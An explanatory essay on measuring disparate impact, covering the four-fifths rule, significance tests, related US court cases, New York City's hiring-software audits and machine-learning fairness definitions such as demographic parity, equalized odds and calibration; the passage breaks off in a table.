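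In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a case about grand jury selection, the Supreme Court observed that in large samples a difference of more than two or three standard deviations would make a social scientist doubt that chance was the cause. Later that year, it applied the same reasoning to teacher hiring in *Hazelwood School District v. United States*. Random selection produces a difference of two standard deviations or more, in either direction, about one time in 20.

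The test shows why the case of 1 out of 4 against 2 out of 5 means little. If three places went by lottery to nine people, a group of four would get one place or none 60% of the time. The ratio is also unstable. If the employer selects one more person from the group of four, the rates become 50% and 40%, so the ratio rises from 0.625 to exactly 0.8 and the other group now has the lower rate. The agencies' questions and answers give a similar example, in which 3 of 20 men and 1 of 10 women are selected. The ratio is 0.67, but the agencies would not ask for evidence of validity on the basis of such small numbers alone.

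Large samples cause the opposite problem. With 100,000 people in each group, luck cannot explain selection rates of 48% and 50%. The group with the lower rate loses 2,000 places, but each member's chance of selection is only two percentage points lower. A court can use a significance test to rule out luck, but not to decide whether a gap is big enough to matter. Almost any gap will be significant when software screens hundreds of thousands of applicants, while even a wide gap may not be significant at a small employer. If the hiring example had a twentieth as many applicants, with 20 of 40 selected from group A and 3 of 10 from group B, the ratio would still be 0.6, but the difference would shrink to 1.1 standard deviations.

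Pass rates of 98% and 99.5% correspond to failure rates of 2% and 0.5%, a fourfold difference. A similar gap appeared in Boston, where the police department tested officers' hair for drugs. Over eight years, about 1.3% of Black officers and cadets tested positive for cocaine, compared with just under 0.3% of white ones. The ratio of the pass rates was 0.99, well above the four-fifths threshold. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), a federal appeals court held that the officers had proved a disparity because the difference was statistically significant, and it declined to let the four-fifths rule override that finding. The city could still defend the test as job-related.

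The four-fifths rule cannot detect unequal failure rates when a procedure passes at least 80% of every group, because the lowest pass rate is then at least 0.8 and the highest is at most 1, so their ratio is at least 0.8. At low selection rates, the rule is strict about small differences. Selection rates of 1% and 2% give a ratio of 0.5, although the gap is only one percentage point, half the gap between 48% and 50%. The corresponding rejection rates, 99% and 98%, are nearly equal. Both comparisons are accurate, since an applicant from the less successful group has half the chance of a job, and almost everyone in both groups is rejected. Anyone applying the p%-rule to a classifier has to choose which outcome to count, and when one outcome is rare, that choice can determine whether the classifier passes.

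### A fair total and an unfair stage

Hiring usually has several stages, and the ratio can be calculated for each one or for the whole process. Under the Guidelines' "bottom line" policy, the agencies usually leave the individual stages alone if the final selection rates show no adverse impact. They make exceptions for a stage that prolongs the effects of earlier discrimination in job assignments, and for requirements that courts have already found unrelated to similar jobs, such as height minimums.

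In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court considered whether employers could use the bottom line as a defence. Connecticut required employees who wanted to become permanent supervisors in its welfare department to pass a written test. It then used an affirmative-action programme to choose among those who had passed.

| | Took the test | Passed | Promoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black candidates | 48 | 26 (54%) | 11 (23%) |
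| White candidates | 259 | 206 (80%) | 35 (14%) |

The impact ratio for the test was 0.68. Winnie Teal and three other Black employees were already working as provisional supervisors, but they failed the test and lost their chance of promotion. The state argued that Black candidates were ultimately promoted at a higher rate than white candidates.

The Court ruled for the employees by five votes to four. Justice Brennan wrote that Title VII protects individuals, so an employer cannot justify a barrier to one Black employee by promoting another. Justice Powell objected in dissent that disparate impact is by definition a claim about groups. He argued that a plaintiff who relies on group figures to prove harm should not be able to dismiss group figures that disprove it. He also predicted that some employers would respond by dropping tests or hiring by quota.

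Powell was right that nobody can see a disparate impact by looking at one person. But the employees were complaining about a test that the state had not shown to be relevant to the job, and the later promotions did not make it more relevant. The final promotion rates of 14% and 23% give a ratio of 0.59, so the process that Connecticut offered as proof of fairness would fail a symmetric 80%-rule because white candidates were promoted at the lower rate.

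After *Teal*, the bottom-line policy still described which cases the agencies would choose to pursue, but it does not bind private plaintiffs. So if a company uses software to reject applicants before an interview and the software's own ratio is poor, an acceptable ratio among the people it finally hires does not protect it.

### The choice of baseline

The p%-rule compares groups within a fixed set of people, usually those who applied, so whether an employer passes can depend on who is counted. Suppose the employer in the hiring example advertises in a way that puts off 80 of the 200 people in group B, all of whom it would have rejected. Now 120 apply and the employer still hires 60, so group B's selection rate is 50% and the impact ratio rises from 0.6 to 1, although nobody in group B is better off. The formula doesn't account for this situation, but the exception for discouraged applicants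 in section 4D does.

Courts have accepted baselines other than the applicant pool, such as the census figures in *Griggs* and the national height figures in *Dothard v. Rawlinson*, the Alabama prison case. The Supreme Court allowed the height figures partly because women who knew they didn't meet the height requirement might never have applied.

The Court is now considering a dispute about baselines in school admissions. Four selective middle schools in Montgomery County, Maryland, changed their admissions policy to take account of poverty at applicants' schools. Asian American pupils were concentrated in more affluent schools, and their share of places fell. According to ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026), a parents' group sued in 2020, alleging that the district had designed the policy to admit more Black and Latino pupils at the expense of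 Asian Americans. The district later replaced an extra entrance exam with what it calls a "colorblind lottery". Pupils qualify for the lottery through standardised tests, but those from more affluent schools need higher marks.

The lower courts dismissed the case because Asian Americans still made up a larger share of admitted pupils than of applicants. On 19 October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to decide whether the parents must show that the group's share of admitted pupils was smaller than its share of applicants. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 pupils apply for 100 places and 300 of the applicants belong to group A.

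| | Group A (300 applicants) | Everyone else (700 applicants) | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier policy | 50 places (16.7%) | 50 places (7.1%) | 0.43 |
| New policy | 33 places (11.0%) | 67 places (9.6%) | 0.87 |

Group A makes up 30% of the applicants and gets 33% of the places, so it is not harmed relative to the applicant pool. But it has lost a third of the places it had under the earlier policy. Under the four-fifths rule, the new policy is an improvement because the ratio rises from clearly failing to passing.

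The parents argue that if the applicant pool is the baseline, a government could set a racial target, meet it and never have to explain its motives. This argument is strong in their case because their equal protection claim depends on purpose, and officials can act on a discriminatory purpose whatever share of places a group ends up with. The argument would be weaker in an ordinary disparate-impact case because the results of an earlier policy are not a neutral baseline. That policy may have contained an unjustified barrier, and an employer that removed it would appear to harm the group that had benefited from it.

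A ruling for the parents would revive their lawsuit without deciding it. PRRAC (2026), a civil rights organisation that supports policies like the district's, points out that a lower court could still uphold the plan. It worries more that the justices will go beyond the question before them. Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* notes that the decision could also affect how disparate impact works in employment.

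### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, made the impact ratio a routine calculation for hiring software. The law's annual audit covers sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women, but not age or disability. As in the four-fifths rule, auditors compare each category with the one that does best. They may leave out any category with less than 2% of the people in the data.

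Many tools give applicants a score and leave the cut-off to the employer, so there is no selection rate to calculate. For these tools the city's rules use a *scoring rate*, the share of a category whose scores are above the median for everyone in the sample. The auditor divides each category's scoring rate by the highest one:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{share of the category scoring above the median}}{\text{share of the highest-scoring category above the median}}.$$

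The median is a convenient cut-off, but few employers would choose it. Suppose 416 of the 800 applicants in group A and 84 of the 200 in group B score above the median. The scoring rates are 52% and 42%, a ratio of 0.81. With the same scores, the employer might interview only the top 100 applicants, 95 of them from group A. The selection rates would then be 11.9% and 2.5%, a ratio of 0.21. An auditor who knew the employer's real cut-off could report the second ratio, but the scoring rate compares the groups only at the median.

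The published ratio may not describe the employer's own applicants. The rules allow several employers that use the same tool to rely on one audit of their pooled data, and a tool that treats groups alike on average could still treat them differently at one company.

Few employers seem to have published anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. The researchers called the result "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law. An employer with a low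 ratio also has a reason to decide that it is exempt, since a published audit could help someone sue.

The city's own checks were not much more informative. A December 2025 audit by the state comptroller found that city officials had looked at 32 companies and identified one problem. The state's auditors examined the same companies and identified at least 17 potential violations.

Researchers can calculate the ratio without an employer's cooperation by running their own experiments. In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions* (2025), David Rozado gave 22 language models pairs of résumés for 70 occupations, with a woman's name on one and a man's on the other, and asked which candidate was better qualified. He then swapped the names and asked again, so that each résumé appeared equally often under a woman's name and a man's. Across 30,800 decisions, the models chose the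 woman 56.9% of the time and the man 43.1%. The impact ratio is 0.76, which fails the four-fifths rule. A one-way version of the rule designed to protect women would divide the women's rate by the men's, and the result of 1.32 would pass.

Because Rozado swapped the names, differences in qualifications cannot explain the gap, as they might if the selection rates came from real applicants. But the size of the ratio depends partly on the experiment's design. When a model must pick one of two people, the two selection rates add up to 100%, so choosing one group more than 55.6% of the time fails the four-fifths rule. When Rozado had the models rate the résumés one at a time, women's average ratings were only very slightly higher than men's. An employer that interviewed everyone above a fixed rating might therefore see a much smaller disparity than one that used the same model to choose between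 finalists.

### The withdrawal of the Guidelines

The Uniform Guidelines are still in force at the EEOC, though probably not for much longer. On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* at the EEOC's request. The opinion concludes that the Guidelines are unlawful and unconstitutional because they contemplate liability for unequal effects without regard to an employer's likely intent.

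Much of the opinion's criticism concerns what an employer must do after a ratio comes out low. The Office of Legal Counsel counted 34 "essential" items of documentation for one kind of validation study, 19 for another and 25 for a third. It argued that such heavy requirements push employers to adjust their decisions by race instead. It also objected to the calculation itself, since an employer must analyse results by group to know whether a procedure has an adverse impact. Because nearly every procedure has some impact on some group, it argued, the Guidelines in effect bring race into almost every employment practice.

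The complaint about paperwork is reasonable, particularly for small employers, but the proposed replacement goes much further. The office would presume that tests and background checks are job-related, and would allow liability only for irrational or arbitrary practices. That is hard to reconcile with the burden of proof that Congress placed on employers in 1991. The opinion does not settle the matter because it lacks the force of law, as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out. The firm expects employers to use the opinion's arguments in court.

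Other agencies have moved faster than the EEOC. The federal personnel office, OPM, removed the Guidelines from its hiring regulations in an interim rule that took effect on 31 July, but kept the requirement that federal agencies use job-related selection methods. The Labor Department rescinded its own copy of the Guidelines, which covered federal contractors, along with other contractor regulations in *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* (2026), effective 26 October.

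The EEOC's withdrawal has not taken effect. The agency planned to issue a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027 (*The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda*, National Law Review, 2026). The last reported step was the White House review in October. A separate proposal, which must first go out for public comment, would end the duty to keep selection records by race, sex and ethnicity.

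Withdrawal would remove the federal agencies' main guide to measuring a disparity and validating a test. In private lawsuits, courts could still consider impact ratios and significance tests, whose calculation never depended on the Guidelines. Employers could no longer rely on the Guidelines' validation procedures as an officially recognised way to prove that a test is job-related. The National Law Review advises employers to keep their validation records, because courts may still judge tests by the same standards after the withdrawal.

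## From a ratio to statistical independence

For a yes/no output, the 100%-rule, or demographic parity, is the same as requiring *statistical independence*, which means that learning a person's group does not change the probability that the person will be selected:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid B) = P(\hat{Y}=1).$$

The overall selection rate is the average of the two groups' rates, weighted by group size, so the two groups' rates are equal exactly when each equals the overall rate. Their rejection rates are then equal too, because each is 100% minus a selection rate. Researchers also call equal selection rates statistical parity or independence.

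In the hiring example, the employer selected 46% of all applicants, but 50% of group A and 30% of group B, so knowing an applicant's group changes the estimated chance that the applicant was hired. Knowing the outcome also changes the estimated chance that an applicant belongs to group B, which makes up 20% of the applicants but only 13% of the people hired. The balanced error rate measures how well someone can guess the group from the outcome, by averaging the guesser's error rates on the two groups.

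A lower $p$ allows a limited departure from independence, which *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (2025) expresses as two inequalities, one for each group. With 460 jobs to fill, the 80%-rule lets group A's rate rise to about 47.9% while group B's falls to about 38.3%. Group B's rate can be further from the overall 46% because the group is smaller.

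### Ratio or difference

Researchers often subtract selection rates instead of dividing them. In the hiring example the difference is 20 percentage points and the ratio is 0.6. The two measures are connected by

$$\text{difference} = (1 - \text{ratio}) \times \text{higher selection rate}.$$

Researchers commonly treat a difference below 10 points as acceptable, though *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) points out that this is a convention and not a legal standard. The 10-point limit and the 80%-rule coincide when the higher rate is 50%. Above that, the 10-point limit is stricter. For example, rates of 90% and 75% pass the 80%-rule with a ratio of 0.83 but differ by 15 points. Below 50%, the 80%-rule is stricter, as it was for the earlier rates of 1% and 2%.

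*FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) found large disagreements of this kind in models that answer questions about images. The researchers showed eight models 1,505 photographs of faces and asked questions such as whether the person was in pain or needed immediate medical attention. These questions cannot be answered from a face alone, and the researchers counted answers like "sick" and "urgent" as adverse. InternVL3 gave adverse healthcare answers 0.9% of the time for Black people and 0.1% for Asian people, a gap of 0.8 points but a ninefold ratio. Llama-3.2-Vision gave them 58.0% of the time for men and 46.2% for women, a gap of 11.8 points but a ratio of only 1.3. The ninefold ratio is fragile because, with 171 Asian faces and six scored questions, 0.1% amounts to a single answer, and one more would have roughly halved the ratio.

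The difference has the advantage of being the same size whether one counts selections or rejections. The ratio is more informative about relative chances when an outcome is rare. With either measure, researchers must decide which outcome is good. If a lender's program predicts default, the group with the higher rate of positive predictions is at a disadvantage.

### Several answers, or a number

Many programs give more than two answers. An employer might sort applicants into "interview", "reserve list" and "reject".

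| | Interview | Reserve list | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (800) | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Group B (200) | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Everyone | 50% | 26% | 24% |

The groups have equal interview rates, but group B's members are twice as likely to be rejected outright. Aghaei, Azizi and Vayanos (2019), in *Learning Optimal and Fair Decision Trees for Non-Discriminative Decision-Making*, therefore require independence for every possible answer $y$, so that $P(y \mid \text{group}) = P(y)$. Their disparate-impact index adds up the departures:

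$$\text{index} = \sum_{y} \sum_{\text{groups } g} \bigl| P(y) - P(y \mid g) \bigr|.$$

For the table above, the reserve list contributes 0.04 for group A and 0.16 for group B, rejection contributes the same amounts, and interviews contribute nothing, for a total of 0.40. The original hiring decision, with rates of 50% and 30%, also scores 0.40. The index measures how much the outcomes depend on the group, but it doesn't show which group is worse off or whether the disparity concerns a job or a place on a reserve list. *Fair Wasserstein Coresets* (2023) uses a version based on division, which requires each $P(y \mid g)/P(y)$ to be close to 1. For group B and the reserve list, this ratio is 0.10/0.26, or 0.38.

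For numerical predictions, such as a salary, Aghaei and colleagues compare averages. If a program offers group A an average of \$50,000 and group B an average of \$40,000, and the average for all 1,000 people is \$48,000, the index is \$2,000 + \$8,000 = \$10,000. They acknowledge that the whole distributions should match, but say they used averages because requiring this would make the calculation intractable.

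### Scores and thresholds

Groups with equal average scores can still be treated very unequally. Suppose four people in group A score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and four in group B score 0, 2, 3 and 5. Both groups average 2.5, so the index for numerical predictions is zero, but their selection rates can still differ depending on where the employer sets the threshold.

| Threshold | Group A selected | Group B selected |
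|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 75% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 75% |
| 2.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 3.5 | 25% | 25% |
| 4.5 | 0% | 25% |

With a cutoff of 2.5, the program satisfies demographic parity exactly. With a cutoff of 4.5, it selects one person from group B and nobody from group A, so the ratio is zero. Since 2.5 is also the median score, a New York City scoring-rate audit would miss the disparity at 4.5.

Selection rates are equal at every threshold only if the score is independent of the group, meaning that for every $t$, the same share of each group scores above $t$. *Wasserstein Fair Classification* (2019) calls this *strong demographic parity*. One way to measure how far a score falls short is the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which scores would have to move to turn one group's distribution into the other's. Pairing the scores above in order gives gaps of 1, 0, 0 and 1, so the distance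 is 0.5. *Mitigating Discrimination in Insurance with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2023) notes that a distance of zero is equivalent to strong demographic parity. For yes/no outcomes, the distance is the difference in selection rates, so *Distributionally Fair Stochastic Optimization using Wasserstein Distance* (2024) treats it as a generalisation of demographic parity.

An employer with a permanent, known cut-off does not need the stronger condition. But cut-offs change with the number of vacancies, and *AdapFair* (2024) warns that a cut-off that gives parity in one data set may not give it in another.

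### When the base rates differ

If the labels are accurate and the base rates are 50% for group A and 30% for group B, even a perfect predictor has the same selection rates as in the hiring example, so its impact ratio is 0.6 and it fails the four-fifths rule.

The employer can raise the ratio only by making mistakes. Even if it otherwise chooses as well as possible, the numbers are as follows.

| | Selected from A | Selected from B | Ratio | Mistakes |
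|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect prediction | 400 | 60 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 80%-rule, with extra hires | 400 | 80 | 0.8 | 20 |
| Parity, with extra hires | 400 | 100 | 1 | 40 |
| Parity, with 460 jobs | 368 | 92 | 1 | 64 |

In the last row, the employer turns away 32 good candidates from group A and hires 32 people from group B who would not do the job well. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) notes that demographic parity rules out a perfect classifier whenever the label is correlated with the group. Researchers therefore proposed conditions that a perfect classifier would satisfy.

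### Equalized odds

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed comparing people who have the same true label. A classifier satisfies *equalized odds* if

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A, Y=y) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid B, Y=y) \quad \text{for } y = 0 \text{ and } y = 1.$$

Here $Y$ is the true label. Good candidates must have the same chance of selection whichever group they belong to, and so must poor candidates. A weaker condition, *equal opportunity*, requires this only for good candidates.

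Take a classifier that selects 80% of good candidates and 20% of poor ones in each group. It satisfies equalized odds, but it selects 50% of group A and 38% of group B, a ratio of 0.76. In general, if a classifier selects a share $u$ of good candidates and a share $v$ of poor ones in both groups, a group with base rate $b$ has a selection rate of $v + (u-v)b$. The gap between the groups is therefore

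$$(u - v)(b_A - b_B).$$

This is zero only if the base rates are equal or $u = v$, and when $u = v$ the classifier does no better than random selection. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, reach the same conclusion and give the hypothetical example of a bank shortlisting mortgage applications. A third of its 6,000 older applicants repay on time, compared with a tenth of its 2,000 younger ones. The bank can satisfy both conditions by shortlisting 30% of both good and bad risks in each group, but this is no better than drawing applicants at random.

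### Calibration

*Calibration* applies to scores that estimate a probability. Of the people in each group who receive a score of 0.7, 70% should have a positive label:

$$P(Y=1 \mid R=r, A) = P(Y=1 \mid R=r, B) = r,$$

where $R$ is the score. Carey and Wu also describe a weaker condition, *sufficiency*, which requires the two probabilities to be equal but not to match the score.

Within each group, the average of a calibrated score equals the base rate, which is 0.5 for group A and 0.3 for group B in the example, so the score cannot be independent of the group. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that calibration also conflicts with a version of equalized odds for scores. Their version requires people with positive labels to have the same average score in both groups, and likewise people with negative labels.

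The reason takes only a few lines. Call those two averages $m_1$ and $m_0$. In a group with base rate $b$, the overall average score is $b m_1 + (1-b) m_0$, and calibration makes this equal to $b$. Rearranging gives

$$(1-b)\,m_0 = b\,(1-m_1).$$

If $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the same for both groups, this equation can hold for both only if their base rates are equal or prediction is perfect ($m_0 = 0$ and $m_1 = 1$).

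The conflict arose in practice over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Critics showed that it more often overstated the risk for Black defendants and understated it for white ones. Its defenders replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. Both claims can be true when base rates differ between the groups and prediction is imperfect.

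### Individual fairness

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, began with pairs of people instead of groups. They assume a distance $d(x, x')$ that measures how different two people are for the task at hand, and they allow a classifier to select people with some probability. For a yes/no decision, the classifier is *individually fair* if every pair satisfies

$$\bigl| P(\text{select } x) - P(\text{select } x') \bigr| \leq d(x, x').$$

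Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. Two applicants at a distance of 0.05 can differ by at most five percentage points in their chance of selection. A strict pass mark of 70 breaks the condition if applicants with marks of 69 and 70 are close together, because the first is certain to fail and the second to pass.

The definition depends entirely on the distance. Dwork and colleagues suggest that a regulator or civil rights organisation could supply it, and want it to be public and open to revision. Hardt and colleagues object that a suitable distance can be hard to find in practice.

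In the example with different base rates, let the distance be 0 between equally qualified applicants and 1 between a good candidate and a poor one. The perfect predictor is individually fair, despite its 20-point gap. If the employer also insists on demographic parity, very little choice remains. Good candidates from either group must have the same chance $u$, and poor candidates the same chance $v$, so parity requires

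$$0.5u + 0.5v = 0.3u + 0.7v.$$

The only solution is $u = v$, which gives every applicant the same chance. *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) proves a related conflict between the Lipschitz condition and the most accurate numerical predictions that satisfy parity.

### Whether to trust the labels

Equalized odds, calibration and the "perfect" predictor all depend on labels. Aghaei and colleagues give the example of a company that never promotes women, although they perform as well as men. Its records contain no evidence of the women's merit. A classifier whose error rates on those records are equal for men and women can still have a disparate impact, because any gap between the two groups' recorded base rates carries over into their selection rates.

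The figures of 50% and 30% might have a similar origin. Half of each group might do the job well, but biased managers recorded success for all 400 good candidates in group A and only 60 of the 100 in group B. A program that reproduces these records perfectly then satisfies equalized odds when measured against them, but rejects 40 good candidates from group B. Demographic parity exposes the gap because it does not use the labels. Bargh and colleagues think many legal and professional frameworks rely on it for this reason.

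The usual objection to demographic parity is that it ignores real differences between people. Suppose group A has 800 candidates, 50% of them good, and group B has 200, 30% of them good. An employer could hire the best half of group A and a random half of group B. It would then hire 400 good candidates from group A, and 30 good and 70 poor ones from group B, yet the ratio of selection rates would be 1. Hardt and colleagues note that this can happen without malice when a company has little data on the smaller group. Dwork and colleagues describe a malicious version, in which a company picks unqualified members of a group to justify discriminating against that group later. Parity also allows a system to treat all groups equally badly. When Khazaie and colleagues asked about roles or conditions that a face cannot reveal, Llama-3.2-Vision guessed 99% of the time, with a gap of 0.7 percentage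 points between groups.

Parity can also be expensive. Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 to simulate a lender that makes money only on borrowers with at least an 82% chance of avoiding default. They calculated its profit under several rules as a share of the maximum possible.

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One cut-off for all races | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
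| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Under a single cut-off, Black applicants who would not have defaulted found it much harder to qualify than others did, and demographic parity reversed this. The sizes of these losses are illustrative, because the researchers counted a default on any of a person's accounts, which is far more common than default on one new loan. The three fairness rules also used separate cut-offs by race, which Title VII prohibits for employment tests.

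Supporters of parity can respond by adding protection for individuals. Dwork and colleagues propose "fair affirmative action", which requires equal outcomes across groups and similar treatment for similar people within each group, while disturbing comparisons between groups as little as possible. This prevents a company from deliberately choosing the wrong members of group B. The method still departs from measured qualifications, but its supporters could argue that unequal opportunities have hidden some people's potential.

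Statistics alone cannot settle whether the labels or the differences are legitimate. Hardt and colleagues show this with two imaginary scoring systems. The first combines an applicant's financial record with a proxy for race, such as a great-great-grandfather's profession. The second uses wealth, which in this example directly determines the chance of repayment. The researchers chose the numbers so that groups, labels and scores have the same joint distribution in both systems. Any test that uses only those three variables must produce the same result for both systems, even though only the first profiles people by race.

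### Legitimate factors and proportional equality

A middle course is to require equal selection rates only among people who are alike in some legitimate respect. Carey and Wu list this as *conditional statistical parity*:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A, L=\ell) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid B, L=\ell) \quad \text{for every value } \ell,$$

where $L$ is the legitimate factor. Suppose that the 1,000 applicants in the hiring example were applying for two different jobs.

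| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 360 of 600 (60%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| Job 2 | 40 of 200 (20%) | 30 of 150 (20%) |
| Total | 400 of 800 (50%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |

The selection rates are equal within each job. The overall gap exists because most of group B applied for job 2, which is harder to get. If the applicants chose freely, the employer has a good explanation for the gap, but if its recruiters steered group B towards job 2, comparing rates within each job hides the steering.

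The choice of $L$ can therefore decide the dispute. Duke Power could have compared only people with high-school diplomas and found that its diploma rule excluded nobody of either race. But the dispute in *Griggs* was about whether the company could justify requiring a diploma. Using equalized odds is a similar choice, with the label as the legitimate factor.

Biswas and Mukherjee (2019), in *Fairness Through the Lens of Proportional Equality*, keep the ratio but replace its fixed target. Under *proportional equality*, the ratio of predicted positives must be close to the ratio of true base rates:

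$$\left| \frac{P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid B)}{P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A)} - \frac{P(Y=1 \mid B)}{P(Y=1 \mid A)} \right| \leq \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small allowance. With base rates of 50% and 30% the target is 0.6, so a perfect predictor passes. The researchers were particularly concerned with base rates that change after training, which can leave a classifier reproducing an outdated gap. Since nobody knows the true labels of new cases in advance, they estimated each group's current base rate and adjusted the predictions to match. They tested the method on records of reoffending, income and credit.

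| Data set | True ratio | Ordinary classifier | Adjusted classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| Adult Income | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| German Credit | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

The ordinary classifiers exaggerated the recorded difference between groups in all three cases, and the adjustment changed accuracy by at most 4.1 percentage points. Even someone who accepts the recorded differences has no reason to accept a larger gap.

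Proportional equality has serious gaps as a definition of fairness, though. An employer that hired 400 weak candidates from group A and 60 weak candidates from group B would still meet the required ratio of 0.6. If the recorded base rates reflect managers' bias, the rule requires the resulting disparity, since equal selection rates would miss the target. *Facets of Disparate Impact* (Briscoe and Gebremedhin, 2024) also uses base rates as a benchmark, subtracting each group's base rate from its selection rate, so its measure also depends on trustworthy labels.

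### Combined subgroups

A selection process can satisfy demographic parity by sex and by race and still treat one combination of the two very badly.

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| Black men | 200 | 95 | 47.5% |
| White women | 200 | 95 | 47.5% |
| White men | 550 | 205 | 37.3% |

The employer selects 40% of women (100 of 250) and 40% of men (300 of 750). It also selects 40% of Black applicants (100 of 250) and 40% of white applicants (300 of 750), so the impact ratios for sex and race are both exactly 1. But it selects Black women at about a fifth of the rate for Black men or white women. The totals for sex and race don't show this disadvantage because they combine Black women with these two groups, whose selection rates are high.

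The remedy is to treat each combination as its own group, as New York City's audits do. The impact ratio for Black women is then 0.21.

An audit can still miss other subsets. Dwork and colleagues describe an advertiser that shows a product to equal shares of two groups, but picks people who are likely to want it from one group and people who are very unlikely to want it from the other. Adding more attributes to the audit helps only while the subgroups are large enough to measure. The photographs in *FairLens* cover two sexes, five racial categories and three age bands, for 30 combinations. Of the 1,505 photographs, 110 show people aged 60 or over and 83 show people in the racial category "Other". If age and race were unrelated, only about six photographs would show someone in both categories, or three of each sex. A single changed answer could then move a subgroup's rate on a question by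 33 percentage points.

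## Testing and repairing data so that the group cannot be predicted

An impact ratio describes one decision at one threshold. If the features were independent of the group, every decision based on them would satisfy demographic parity, whatever its purpose or threshold. Few real data sets come close to independence, so Feldman and colleagues proposed a weaker condition that an auditor can test. They argued that if nobody can predict the sensitive attribute well from the other data, no decision based on those data can have a large disparate impact.

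"Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact" explains the idea with two characters. Alice runs a selection algorithm, and Bob has to check it for disparate impact without seeing how it works. Bob takes the features that the algorithm may use and tries to predict each person's group from them. If even the best possible predictor does badly, the algorithm cannot separate the groups well either, because it has no other information.

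### The balanced error rate

Ordinary accuracy would be a poor measure of Bob's success. Group A makes up 80% of the applicants in the hiring example, so Bob could be right 80% of the time by guessing "A" for everyone. The balanced error rate gives both groups equal weight, whatever their size:

$$\text{BER} = \frac{P(\text{guess } B \mid A) + P(\text{guess } A \mid B)}{2}.$$

A predictor that guesses "A" for everyone is right about every member of group A and wrong about every member of group B, so its balanced error rate is 0.5, the same as tossing a coin. A perfect predictor has a balanced error rate of 0.

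Bob can use the employer's hiring decisions to guess each person's group. Suppose he guesses that everyone the employer hired belongs to group A and everyone it rejected belongs to group B. He is wrong about the 50% of group A that the employer rejected and the 30% of group B that it hired, so his balanced error rate, the average of the two, is 0.40.

### The threshold for the 80%-rule

Write $s_A$ for group A's selection rate and $\beta$ for group B's, where B is the minority. The guess based on the decision then has a balanced error rate of

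$$\frac{(1 - s_A) + \beta}{2} = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{s_A - \beta}{2}.$$

A decision that selects group B at four-fifths of group A's rate or less has $s_A \geq \beta/0.8 = 1.25\beta$. The gap $s_A - \beta$ is then at least $\beta/4$, and so

$$\text{BER} \leq \frac{1}{2} - \frac{\beta}{8}.$$

At $\beta = 0.3$ the threshold is 0.4625. The hiring decision, at 0.40, is well below it, as its ratio of 0.6 implies.

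To use this result in reverse, Bob trains the best predictor of the group that he can. If its balanced error rate is above the threshold and no other predictor could do better, then no decision that selects 30% of group B can have a ratio of 0.8 or less, because such a decision would itself predict the group with a lower balanced error rate.

Feldman and colleagues also proved the converse, that if a predictor has a low balanced error rate, Alice could produce a disparate impact by selecting everyone it assigns to group A. But this shows only that the data allow a disparate impact, not that Alice's own algorithm has one. In the earlier sports-club example, Bob guesses wrongly from membership for only one person in ten in each group, so his balanced error rate is 0.10 and the data fail his test badly. Yet an employer that selected on test marks alone would have a ratio of exactly 1.

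### Which decisions the certificate covers

Suppose the lowest balanced error rate that any predictor of group can achieve on some data set is 0.49. At $\beta = 0.3$ the data pass the test, since 0.49 is above the threshold of 0.4625. If an employer uses the same data to select 3% of group A and 2% of group B, the ratio of selection rates is 0.67, which fails the 80%-rule. The balanced error rate of this decision is 0.495, which is above the minimum of 0.49, so the decision is possible on data that Bob has certified.

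The threshold depends on the minority's selection rate, so the guarantee covers only decisions that select at least the share of group B that Bob assumed. del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues (2018), in *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory*, made this explicit by restating the theorem with each decision's own selection rate. They also showed that the lowest possible balanced error rate is

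$$\frac{1}{2}\,(1 - d_{TV}),$$

where $d_{TV}$, the *total variation distance*, is the largest gap in selection rates that any decision on the data could produce. A lowest error rate of 0.49 means that no decision can open a gap of more than two percentage points. How much that matters depends on how many people the employer selects.

| Selected from group B | Most it could select from group A | Lowest possible ratio |
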